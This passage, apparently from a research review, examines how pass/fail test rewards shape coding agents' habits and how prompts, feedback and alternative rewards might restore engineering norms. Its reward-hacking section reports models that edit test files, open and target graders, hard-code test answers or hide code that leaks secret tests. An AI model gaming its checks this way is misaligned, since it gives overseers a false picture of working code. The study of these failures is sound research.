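A reward-seeking model has an obvious reason to reward hack. On coding tasks, an agent can edit the test files, skip difficult tests, or look for the script that will grade it. In the shop example, it could add a line that returns a total of 12 whenever the input matches the two orders in the test.

How often models do such things depends heavily on the tasks. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that an early and a late o3 checkpoint reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts and took final actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. The checkpoints searched for the grader or opened it in up to a third of attempts. These rates are high partly because the tasks invited this behavior, and they don't apply to everyday programming.

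Højmark and colleagues also cite several reports on models from 2026. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating at the highest rate of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In its intermediate submissions, the model had hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that such unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward.

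These figures are not a sound basis for ranking models, because a model can think about a grader without cheating it, and the detected rate depends on the detector. Counts of blatant cheating can also miss milder cases, such as a catch-all exception handler that turns a crash into a pass but looks like ordinary careless code.

Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests. Both models learned to get the reward by changing the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how much each model's choice between a loop and a single expression depended on what it believed the grader preferred. The average difference between copies with opposite beliefs rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned changing test files, so the training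 seems to have taught the models more than how to do that.

### Models that were slow to learn hacking

Models do not always exploit a flawed grader when they can. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to get models to hack. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. Some accepted any program that contained a certain comment, and others were much harder to fool. Each problem also had a secure grader, and the researchers treated a program as a possible hack if it passed the exploitable grader but failed the secure one.

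Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, under many variations of reinforcement learning, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two graders' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. That gap overstated the hacking, because some of it came from honest mistakes that the weaker tests missed.

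The researchers then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Because the two models were about equally able to find exploits, this gap reflects a difference in their tendency to use them unasked.

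This fits the point that training can seldom reinforce behavior a model rarely tries. A norm can therefore last a long time because of the starting model's habits, even though the reward does not encourage it. EleutherAI's result offers limited reassurance about the largest models, because stronger models may find exploits more easily and a long training run gives a rare exploit more chances to appear and spread.

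### How few studies isolate the reward

To show that a reward changed a habit, a study has to compare the trained model with both the starting model and a model trained the same way but with a different reward. Without the second comparison, the training data or the algorithm could have caused the change.

| Study | What it measured | Starting point on the same tasks | Same training with another reward |
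|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | Size of repairs | Yes | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Size of repairs | No | Yes |
| Mehta and Chen | How often the agent wrote its own tests | Yes | No |
| Højmark and colleagues, o3 | Reward-seeking | Early checkpoint only | No |
| Højmark and colleagues, Redwood's models | Reward-seeking | Yes | No |

Only Ke and colleagues made both comparisons. For both of their models in both languages, small repairs made up a smaller share of passing repairs after training. Random drift would be unlikely to produce the same change in all four cases. But they did not report whether larger repairs passed more often before training, so it is unclear whether the change happened in the way the theory describes. Training with random rewards would also help, by showing how much repairs grow when the reward doesn't depend on correctness.

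None of these studies measured patch size, error handling or running time in a coding agent before and after training on tests alone. Developers who save checkpoints during training could make this comparison without training another model. They could give each checkpoint the same ordinary bug reports, apply the block-removal test that Goel and colleagues used on finished agents, and run the patched code on missing data and long lists.

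## Can instructions or different rewards bring the norms back?

The remedy that works is also evidence about why a model doesn't follow a norm. If one sentence in the prompt makes a model keep its edits small, the model could already do so but didn't by default. If that sentence fails and further training succeeds, the training probably had to change the model's default behavior. This inference isn't certain, because an agent can miss an instruction, and training can improve a model's ability as well as change its defaults.

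### Asking a model to preserve the code

Zhu and colleagues tested a short instruction as a remedy on their set of short functions with known minimal fixes. Their usual request ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the second version only added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

Average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with a drop in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The repairs also added 26.6% less branching and nesting. The average share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%, even as the models preserved more of the code.

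The models responded to different degrees, as these results without extended reasoning show:

| Model | Excess, usual request | Excess, with the added clause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.152 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.285 |

The instruction cut GPT-5.5's excess almost in half, which suggests the model could avoid much of its over-editing when asked. But even with the instruction, it had more than twice the excess that Opus 4.7 had without it.

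More specific wording worked better. On Qwen3-14B, the excess was 0.123 with the usual request and 0.074 with the added clause. It was 0.050 when the model was told to locate the bug before fixing it, 0.035 when it was asked for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 when it was given a limit of three lines. The model passed the tests at least as often with each of these wordings as with the usual request, so it was evidently already able to make nearly minimal repairs.

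General appeals to quality seem to be less effective. In an experiment in the review *Beyond Passing Tests*, four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, received an instruction naming the quality they should aim for. With one attempt per task, the instruction increased maintainability issues by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines, from a starting level of between 21 and 29. The tasks already stated a requirement of this kind, so the extra instruction may have had little to add. Still, "write maintainable code" leaves a model to work out what to do, unlike a specific instruction such as "keep the original code."

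### The same request in whole repositories

Requests for small patches look much less useful in Luo and colleagues' comparison of 28 repair systems, grouped by whether their prompts asked for minimal changes. Systems with an explicit request changed 209% more lines than the developers on average, compared with 191% more for systems with no request and 50% more for systems whose prompts only implied that patches should be small.

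These results don't necessarily contradict the experiment on short functions. Zhu and colleagues changed one clause and kept the model and the bugs the same, whereas the 28 systems also differ in their models, tools and procedures. Some developers may have added the request because their system's patches were too large. A hint working far better than an explicit instruction would also be surprising, so other differences between the systems probably explain much of the pattern. Luo and colleagues treat the pattern only as an association.

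The task matters too. In a ten-line function with one wrong token, the model can see everything it should preserve. An agent in a repository can't tell what a minimal patch would be until it has found the cause of the problem and decided how far the fix should reach.

An agent also works for much longer after reading the instruction, and it may edit the code again whenever a test fails. Systems that repeatedly revised their patches changed 406% more lines than the developers did, compared with 96% more for other systems. A one-sentence instruction at the start may not be enough to prevent this.

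A second experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that models can shorten repository patches when that is the whole task. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the issue, the relevant code and a finished patch, and prompted it to produce a more concise one:

| System that wrote the patch | Extra lines compared with developers | Issues solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 691% → 42% | 333 → 303 |
| Moatless | 133% → 22% | 354 → 310 |
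| OpenHands | 127% → 8% | 359 → 330 |
| Agentless | 18% → 1% | 254 → 215 |

The patches became much shorter, but each system lost between 8% and 15% of its solved issues. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cut code that was needed.

The small model that Luo and colleagues trained to rewrite patches did learn that distinction, but only in the last stage of its training. The four systems originally solved 325 issues on average. When the researchers only prompted the model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to shorten the patches, the average fell to 293. Fine-tuning it on examples of shortened patches taught it to cut more, but too aggressively, and the average fell further, to 276. They then trained it to prefer the developer's patch over larger versions it had written itself. After that, the average rose to 332, and the patches were the shortest of all.

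### Rules that belong to one project

Telling a model to keep its edits small reminds it of a norm it probably learned from many projects, but an agent has to find a project's own rules before it can follow them. He et al., who described the missing changelog entry in Jinja, built RepoNormBench to test whether a list of such rules would help.

The benchmark has 160 norms, each with an automated check, and 121 tasks from six Python projects. A norm can apply to several tasks, so there are 1,024 task-norm pairs. For each task, the researchers calculated the share of applicable norms that the patch followed, then averaged these shares over the tasks.

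Three inexpensive models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the agent had only the task and the repository. In the second, it also had documentation of the repository generated automatically by a tool called CodeWiki. In the third, it had a list of norms that the researchers' own tool, RepoNorm, had compiled without seeing the tasks.

RepoNorm collects explicit rules from contribution guides and settings, and infers others from the code. In the paper's running example, several Jinja functions return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list. The tool limits this rule to functions that pick out one element, because some other functions that reduce a list to one value behave differently. For an empty list, `sum` returns its starting value and `join` returns empty text. In a sample of the norms it accepted, 86% were correct.

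These are the compliance rates without extra guidance and with the list of norms:

| Type of norm | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution work (tests, documentation, changelog, style) | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Program behaviour and interfaces | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| All norms the task didn't state | 52.1% → 61.3% | 50.1% → 55.8% | 43.4% → 49.7% |

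Without guidance, the agents followed nearly all the norms that affect how the program behaves, which they often had to follow to complete the task. They followed only a quarter to a third of the norms on contribution work. General documentation about the project hardly changed this.

The list of norms helped, which suggests that some breaches happened because the agent never found the rule or didn't realise it applied. Jinja's changelog rule, for example, was already in the repository. But even with the list, the agents broke more than half of the norms on contribution work. The experiment doesn't show why. The agents chose which pages of the list to read, so some may have missed the relevant rule, and others may have read it and not acted on it.

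Very few patches passed all the functional tests and followed every applicable norm. DeepSeek produced such patches on 4 tasks without guidance and on 10 with the list. The other two models did so on 6 and 2 tasks with the list. These numbers are too small to establish that the list makes such patches more common.

Many developers write such rules themselves, in files named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` that give coding agents instructions for the repository. A study of these files, cited by He and colleagues, found that agents generally follow the instructions but don't consistently solve more tasks. This doesn't mean the files fail to convey norms, since an instruction to update the changelog wouldn't be expected to raise test scores. The larger limitation is that somebody has to think of each rule and its exceptions before an agent breaks it.

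### Measurements during the work

An instruction's effect can also be limited to the start of a project. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that on SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extend their own programs, guidance on quality made the first version cleaner, but the code then deteriorated as fast as it did without the guidance.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tests giving agents feedback throughout their work. After every turn that changes code, software measures the cyclomatic complexity of each changed function and gives the agent a list of those above 6. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each condition or loop adds 1.

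The list comes with general advice, such as simplifying nested conditions and testing unusual cases. This advice might help on its own, so the researchers also ran two controls, one in which agents received the advice without the measurements and one in which they received no messages.

They measured the outcome as "erosion", the share of the code's total complexity that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

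E = Σ over complex functions of c√n ÷ Σ over all functions of c√n

Here c is a function's complexity and n is its number of lines. If E is 0.5, half of this weighted complexity is in functions above the threshold. These are the results on SlopCodeBench:

| Model | Effect of the advice alone | Erosion with the advice alone | Further effect of the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
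| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 |

Repeated general advice was nearly enough to get Haiku to write code without very complex functions. The other three models did so consistently only when the feedback named the functions to change. The measurements had smaller effects when agents rebuilt existing libraries, and smaller still when they updated large established projects.

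The score overstates how much simpler the code became. An agent can lower it by splitting a long function into pieces that are used only once. When Chapados and colleagues merged such pieces back together before measuring, only 8% to 18% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained for the three models other than Haiku. Splitting can still help readers. In a manual review of the 20 largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM, 17 divided the code into named, testable concepts. Total branching on SlopCodeBench also fell by 14% to 21% for the three models other than Haiku.

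The feedback had no detectable effect on whether the code passed hidden tests, though the researchers could not rule out a small drop on SlopCodeBench when they combined it with test coverage reports, which list changed lines that the agent's tests don't run. Used alone, the coverage reports increased erosion on SlopCodeBench for three of the four models, so asking for better test coverage worsened another quality of the code.

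Complexity feedback also does little to restore the norms in the shop example. Patches A, B and C all stay well below the limit of 6, so the agent would get no warning about the catch-all block in B or the repeated search in C.

### Rewarding small edits

Prompts and feedback have to accompany every task, whereas a reward can change what the model does by default. Ke and colleagues, who found that rewarding correctness alone made small repairs rarer, also designed a reward for keeping them small. The model writes a group of repairs for the same faulty program, and each repair earns a reward r:

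r = 1 − β × σ((d − m)/s) if it passes the tests

r = 0 if it fails

Here d is the number of changed lines divided by the length of the faulty program, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of d among the passing repairs in the group. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only if enough of the group passes. Otherwise, the reward depends only on correctness.

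Suppose a model writes eight repairs of the shop function, four like patch A and four like patch B, and all pass. Patch A is one standard deviation below the mean and patch B is one above, so σ is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. With β = 0.5, A earns 0.87 and B earns 0.63. Patch C changes as many lines as A, so it would earn the same reward despite its slow search.

The calculation doesn't require a known fix for comparison, unlike the edit-size reward that Zhu and colleagues used. It always ranks a passing repair above a failing one as long as β is below 1. The reward in *CROCODIL* is of the same type.

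Ke and colleagues compared this training with a plain instruction to make minimal changes. The table shows the share of all attempts that passed the tests and changed no more lines than the reference fix did. The researchers did not train the two commercial models.

| Model and language | No instruction | Instruction | Edit-size training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Python | 33.7% | 32.1% | 68.0% |
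| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Python | 60.7% | 66.5% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Verilog | 34.1% | 34.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Verilog | 36.7% | 38.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4, Python | 52.2% | 62.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python | 44.9% | 63.8% | – |

The instruction clearly helped the two commercial models, which suggests that they knew how to make smaller repairs. It did little for the small models, which mostly needed training. Part of the gain from training came from greater skill. The 3B model passed 79% of the Python tests after training, compared with 54% before. On Verilog, small repairs made up about the same share of its passing repairs as before (71% and 74%), so training mainly preserved the model's habit of making small repairs while it got better at repair.

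Training also narrowed the range of repairs that the 3B model tried in Python. A single attempt became more likely to pass, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts would pass fell from 86.5% to 81.1%.

A reward for small edits could encourage the wrong fix where tests are weak. Many of the plausible patches from early repair systems amounted to a single deletion. Returning early from a function may take one line, while fixing the cause of the bad data it received may take ten. If both patches pass the tests, the reward favours the early return. This conflict would seldom arise in the experiments on artificial bugs, because the correct fix was usually tiny too.

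### Comparing patches with human work

Another option is to reward a patch for resembling the one a developer wrote. SWE-RL, a training method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2025, scored each patch by how closely its text matched the developer's patch, without running any tests. This can reward several norms at once, even if nobody has named them. For example, if the developer's patch lets errors surface and avoids a wasteful loop, both choices become part of the target.

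But textual similarity is a crude measure of whether code is good. If an agent changed the plus sign in patch A to a minus, every total would be wrong, but the text would be almost identical. A sound fix that takes a different approach could score much lower. The agent is also rewarded for reproducing any faults in the developer's patch.

A rubric can be more selective. It lists the conditions a good patch should meet, and a language model judges whether the patch meets each one. For the shop function, a rubric could require that an order without an amount still raises an error and that the function goes through the list only once. Multiplying the rubric score by the test result would give a tidy patch that fails the tests a reward of zero.

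How well this works depends on the judge. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study in which a language model's ratings of Python readability had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.02). But in the review's own experiment, a judge whose scores were adjusted for length agreed fairly well with the author's ratings of 440 programs (0.79). Judges often give longer answers higher scores, so training on unadjusted scores could make code more verbose. The review found no study that used a judge's readability or maintainability scores as a reward for code and controlled for length.

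### What laboratories say they train for

Some developers already use training targets beyond passing tests. In 2025 OpenAI said that it had trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, to match human style and the preferences people show in pull requests. Amazon's openly documented recipe, however, uses only a pass/fail reward in its coding-agent stage.

A deployed agent's habits therefore may not come from pass/fail rewards alone. If an agent writes small patches, its developer may have rewarded them. If it over-edits, the developer may have rewarded thoroughness, or tried to reward small patches and failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which came after codex-1, were among the heaviest over-editors in Zhu and colleagues' study, but OpenAI may have trained them differently. We also can't tell from its stated aim how OpenAI measured human preferences or how much weight it gave them compared with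 tests.

This uncertainty affects what we can infer from comparisons of finished commercial models, but not the experiments in which researchers chose the reward themselves.

### When a norm becomes a score

A reward needs a number, so turning a norm into a reward invites reward hacking. The clearest example in *Beyond Passing Tests* is REAL, a project that trained a model with a reward for code quality alone. The model learned to write empty programs or only comments, because an automatic checker finds no faults in code that does nothing. Another study in the review found that effectively empty output got a perfect score on a common maintainability index.

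Requiring the code to pass tests prevents this failure. The methods in the review that avoid it combine a quality reward with a correctness reward. But human reviewers can still reject code that an automated checker accepts. In one user study that the review cites, they rejected 55% of the revisions that a widely used code checker had accepted.

The review's own experiment shows a milder version of the problem. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B:

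| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| Best of four attempts | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Repeated corrections from code checkers | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

In best of four, the software kept whichever of four attempts passed the visible tests with the fewest checker findings. Cognitive complexity measures how hard the branching and nesting are to follow. The reinforcement learning rewarded code that passed its tests and had no findings.

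Repeated corrections nearly halved the number of issues compared with choosing the best of four attempts, but the judge rated the resulting code worse. This pattern held for all four models. Reinforcement learning that rewarded removing issues eliminated about a third of them, but neither clearly improved nor clearly harmed the other two measures. There is little sign that the model learned a broader standard of good code.

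Even a reward that targets the right quality can make that quality worse. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded a model only for small edits, its repairs added 0.28 points of cognitive complexity on average. When the reward also penalized added complexity, the repairs added 0.77 points. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the complexity measure is too coarse for small repairs. They report only one result for each reward, so chance could also have contributed.

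Running times are noisy, so speed is harder to score than it seems. In one study that *Beyond Passing Tests* cites, running times varied by about 12% between runs, while the number of processor instructions varied by only 0.03%. The review tested 22 techniques for making generated code more efficient. All 22 beat a plain single attempt on running time, but only 9 beat it on a score based on instruction counts. If the reward is based on running times, a model could therefore be rewarded for gains that are partly noise.

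Of the three norms, edit size survives this conversion best, at least for small repairs, because experienced developers mostly agree with the measure and a model trained on it also keeps its edits small when fixing new kinds of bug. Measuring efficiency requires inputs large enough to expose waste and a metric steadier than running time. Error handling is the hardest to convert, because counting catch-all blocks would penalise both the one that keeps a web server running and the one that hides a missing amount. Tests that supply bad data and check the response avoid that problem, but someone has to decide the right response in each case.

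Most researchers don't check how their methods affect the qualities they aren't trying to improve. Only 70 of the 628 studies in the review measured any aspect of code quality beyond their target, including 15 of the 124 on training methods. Zhu and colleagues also measured added complexity and general coding ability. But neither they nor Ke and colleagues tested whether models trained to make small edits still let errors surface or avoided slow loops, so the models may have replaced over-editing with one-line fixes like patch C.

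## What keeps human programmers to norms that no test checks?

Human programmers don't follow engineering norms simply by nature, so an agent that breaks them has not necessarily lost something in training. Developers' own patches contain code that no test needs, and maintainers who reviewed already merged human patches rejected about a third of them. Professionals also work with reviewers and colleagues who notice careless code. Students with automatic graders are closer to an agent in training, because the tests often decide their whole mark.

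### Students and repair tools on the same bugs

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) compared students with two early repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (also known as RSRepair), using 998 buggy programs from an introductory C course. The course's students, about 200 in all, wrote six short programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. After each submission, students saw how many tests had passed, but not the tests themselves. They could resubmit until the deadline, and their mark was proportional to the number of tests their last version passed.

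Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and the grader used it to mark the students. Smith and colleagues generated the other, mostly automatically, to cover every branch of a correct solution. They gave the repair tools the instructor's tests, then ran the second suite on the tools' repairs and the students' final versions.

The median repair from each tool passed all of the first suite but only 75% of the second. The students' versions also often failed tests in the second suite, and their results did not differ significantly from either tool's. In an earlier version of the study, with 956 bugs, Smith and colleagues found that GenProg did better than the students by a statistically significant but negligible amount.

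In one case, the researchers swapped the suites and had GenProg work from the generated tests. A student's median function failed one test in each suite. GenProg's repair passed all six generated tests, half of which repeat a number, as in (0, 0, 1). But the repaired function returned 8 instead of 6 for the inputs 6, 2 and 8, and it passed only five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than before the repair. The student rewrote the conditions and got every case right.

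So people can also write code that passes one set of tests and fails another, even when they have the requirements in plain language. The students may not have been aiming at the tests, since a beginner who misunderstood the task would also fail the second suite, and some students never produced a correct program. The study also measures only correctness, so a student's fix could pass both suites and still hide errors or rewrite more than necessary.

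### When only the tests count

Some students do write code just to pass the tests. Kratzke (2019), in *Smart Like a Fox*, looked for tricks in more than 3,300 Java submissions from two first-semester courses. One assignment was to write a function that counts how often a character occurs in a text. One solution listed the test inputs with their correct answers and returned 42 for anything else. This is the same trick as making the shop function return 12 whenever it receives the two orders in the test.

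Other students evaded the purpose of an assignment that required recursion, in which a function calls itself. They wrote a function that called a second function of the same name, which used an ordinary loop. The output was correct, so a test of the output alone couldn't detect this.

Kratzke estimates that about 15% of students exploited the grader and says most tried to solve the problem as intended. He warns against drawing quantitative conclusions, because he mainly inspected submissions that looked suspicious. Hard-coded answers made up 63% of the tricks. He describes them as a last resort for beginners who can't solve the problem. A catch-all block might be a similar last resort for an agent that can't find the cause of a crash.

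Most people don't cheat just because they can. EdSurge's *Online Students are (Mostly) Honest Students, New Study Finds* (2016) describes 533 programming students who could easily view the answers to their exercises. Only about 1% looked before submitting their own. One of the researchers attributed this to a wish to learn.

More experienced students respond to incentives too. *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity* (Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, 2021) describes a third-year software engineering course in which students relied on the grader instead of testing their own code. The next term, the instructors penalized any submission that scored lower than the one before, taking one point off the final mark for a two-point drop.

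| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions per team | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Teams whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median mark | 97% | 96% |
| Average mark | 92% | 82% |

In a survey, 83 of 241 students said they had tested their own code more. But some teams became too cautious. Twelve stopped short of a perfect score to avoid risking the penalty, and one waited so long to submit that it missed the deadline. The instructors had also stopped giving marks for test coverage and removed a 12-hour wait between grading requests, so the penalty was not the only change. Still, removing the wait should have increased submissions, but they fell by about half.

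Students may resubmit often because they need more help, not because they are trying to game the grader. *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments* (2019) found that students who were told only what was wrong asked for feedback more often than those who got more detail, and still did worse.

Evidence about the quality of students' code is mixed. Tigina, Keuning and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Quality of Submissions in Online Programming Courses*, examined 2.4 million passing submissions to JetBrains Academy, a learning platform. An automatic checker found quality issues other than formatting in only 8% of first attempts in Java and 11% in Python. But the platform also grades quality once the tests pass, so these students had a reason to care about it. Keuning, Heeren and Jeuring (2017), in *Code Quality Issues in Student Programs*,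 found that students rarely fixed quality issues and that analysis tools had little effect. However, *Detecting Code Quality Issues in Pre-written Templates* (2023) cites many studies in which such tools improved students' code. Perhaps students respond more when quality counts towards their mark, but these results don't isolate that effect.

Many contest programmers are highly skilled, so inexperience can't explain their habits. A contest grader usually runs each program on large inputs under a time limit, and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards. According to *Removing the Competition from Introductory Competitive Programming* (2026), contests reward concise code that can be opaque. The course it describes gives bonus credit for cleaning up a solution and explaining it, to separate "code that wins a contest" from "code that communicates". A contest programmer would avoid patch C,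 which searches the whole list for every order, because it could exceed the time limit. But contest rules give no reason to make the code easy for a colleague to follow.

People can neglect norms even when no automatic grader scores their work. In the *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (2013), professional developers reviewed scientists' code and found it "not written for others to use". The scientists wanted to write readable, reusable code, but one comment was that quality is "just not on the critical path", meaning that their work didn't depend on it.

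### Paying for one task and not another

Economists have a general explanation for this kind of neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. The contractor's pay is

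w = αx + β

where x is measured performance, α is the rate of pay for it, and β is a fixed wage. In this example, an hour of work costs the contractor the same effort whichever task it goes to. If α is positive, an hour spent on speed earns extra money and an hour spent on detail doesn't, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract of this form sets α to zero and pays only the fixed wage.

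This result holds only if the tasks compete for the contractor's effort. If effort on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can encourage both. The contractor must also be willing to do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, and that up to that point they will divide their time as the employer asks.

The first condition helps explain why a reward based on tests can affect one of an agent's habits so differently from another. Checking its own work helps an agent pass the tests, and Mehta and Chen's agent did more of it after training. But letting errors surface can keep an agent from passing when a catch-all block would prevent a crash.

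The economists' remedy, a fixed wage, has no counterpart when agents are trained with reinforcement learning, because the algorithm learns nothing if every attempt gets the same reward. The nearest equivalents are to train for fewer steps or to use a stronger KL penalty.

Teaching is a real example of the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. Education Next describes a legal version, in which schools spend three weeks each spring on test preparation that raises scores but builds few lasting skills.

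In *Subjective versus Objective Incentives Teacher Productivity* (2022), subjective and objective performance contracts for teachers each raised students' test scores by 0.09 standard deviations. This suggests that paying for broader performance can improve the easily measured part of the work as much as paying for that part directly, at least when a person judges the performance.

### Optimising an incomplete score

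Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result about a machine that maximises a proxy, a score that stands in for what somebody wants. In their model, a person values several attributes, but the proxy includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but increasing any one uses more of a limited resource that they all share.

Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could reduce a missing attribute a little, use the freed resources for something the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

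Their second theorem gives the conditions under which this must make the person worse off. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and the feasible states above any given level of value are bounded, the optimisation eventually pushes total value below any chosen level, however low. The second condition ensures that ever larger gains in one attribute can't make up for ever larger losses in another.

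Suppose a programmer has 12 hours for a task and can spend them on passing the tests or on taking care over everything else. Each activity earns points equal to the base-2 logarithm of the hours spent on it, so doubling the hours adds one point. The total value is the sum of the two, but the proxy counts only the points for tests. The programmer starts with two hours on tests, four on care and six unused.

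| Hours on tests | Hours on care | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.32 | 4.32 |
| 11 | 1 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| 11.5 | 0.5 | 3.52 | 2.52 |

Raising the score helps at first, because the programmer uses the spare hours. After that, every extra hour on tests is taken from care. The score keeps rising slowly while the total falls, eventually below its starting value. Six hours each on tests and care would give the best total, 5.17.

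The damage depends on how far care can fall, so a minimum standard can limit it even though the score ignores care. If a reviewer rejects any work that has had less than an hour of care, the optimisation has to stop at a total of 3.46, which is still better than the starting total.

The theorems don't imply that pass/fail training must destroy every norm. They assume the optimisation continues to the end, whereas a training run stops before then. They also apply only when the attributes compete, which isn't always the case. Patch A, the one-line fix, passes the same shop tests as patch B, so the agent loses nothing by keeping the change small and the error visible.

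Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as the situation changes, or limiting the machine's effect on attributes the proxy leaves out. A KL penalty resembles the second remedy, but a model can still reverse a single habit and incur only a small penalty.

### The unwritten part of a contract

A reward that leaves something out resembles an ordinary contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that contracts between people usually don't specify the right behaviour in every situation, and perhaps can't. People can still rely on them because external structures, including the law and shared norms about what is reasonable, fill the gaps.

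Suppose the shop hires a freelancer to correct its customer totals, and the agreement doesn't mention missing amounts. The freelancer delivers patch B, with its catch-all block, and the next monthly report shows no sales. Saying that nobody had told them not to hide errors would be a poor excuse. The shop could refuse to pay or hire somebody else next time, and a competent freelancer would know this before writing the patch.

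A language model can learn about these expectations from human text and may explain them well. But in pass/fail training, the tests are the only part of the agreement that affects the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI that can connect an incomplete instruction to the norms around it, as people do.

### What constrains a professional

Besides tests, code review is the most direct constraint on professional programmers. A reviewer can reject a patch that passes every test, and programmers tidy their code beforehand because they expect this. When a coding agent is trained only on whether tests pass, nobody reads its patches. Developers can base the reward partly on another model's judgment of the code, but this discourages only the faults that the model detects reliably.

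A programmer's reputation outlasts any single patch. Colleagues learn whose code needs extra checking, and they may stop trusting a programmer who often hides errors. In training, an agent's reward for each attempt depends only on that attempt, so a fault that would surface months later does not reduce it. The company that sells the agent has a reputation to protect, so complaints from users may affect how it trains the next model, but this correction is slow and indirect.

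Many programmers also have to maintain their own code. This matters because, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people who own an asset have a reason to look after it, which makes strong rewards for immediate output less dangerous. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay for sales or profit. An agent's training task usually ends when the tests run, so the agent never has to deal with the code again. Developers could change this by training agents on sequences of tasks like those in SWE-Maintain, where an agent builds on its own earlier changes.

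The effort of writing code discourages people from making unnecessary changes. A model can write another fifty lines in seconds, and the extra lines don't reduce its reward unless the developers penalise length or the agent runs out of steps or context. But effort can also discourage good engineering. A tired programmer might add a catch-all exception handler because finding the source of a bad order could take all afternoon.

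Finally, many programmers care about the purpose of their work. Most of the students in the EdSurge article tried the exercises themselves although they could have looked up the answers. Habits from pretraining might have a similar effect in an agent, and may partly explain why EleutherAI's models were slow to exploit faulty graders. But a pass/fail reward doesn't protect such habits if breaking them helps the agent pass. Whether the late o3 checkpoint kept its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded, so it seems to have been guided more by the grader than by the purpose of the work.

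### Is it the agent, the incentive or the number of attempts?

A professional programmer and an agent in training differ in how they learn, what they gain from good work, and how many attempts they make. Comparing their finished code can't separate the effects of these differences, so the more useful studies change one and hold the others as steady as possible.

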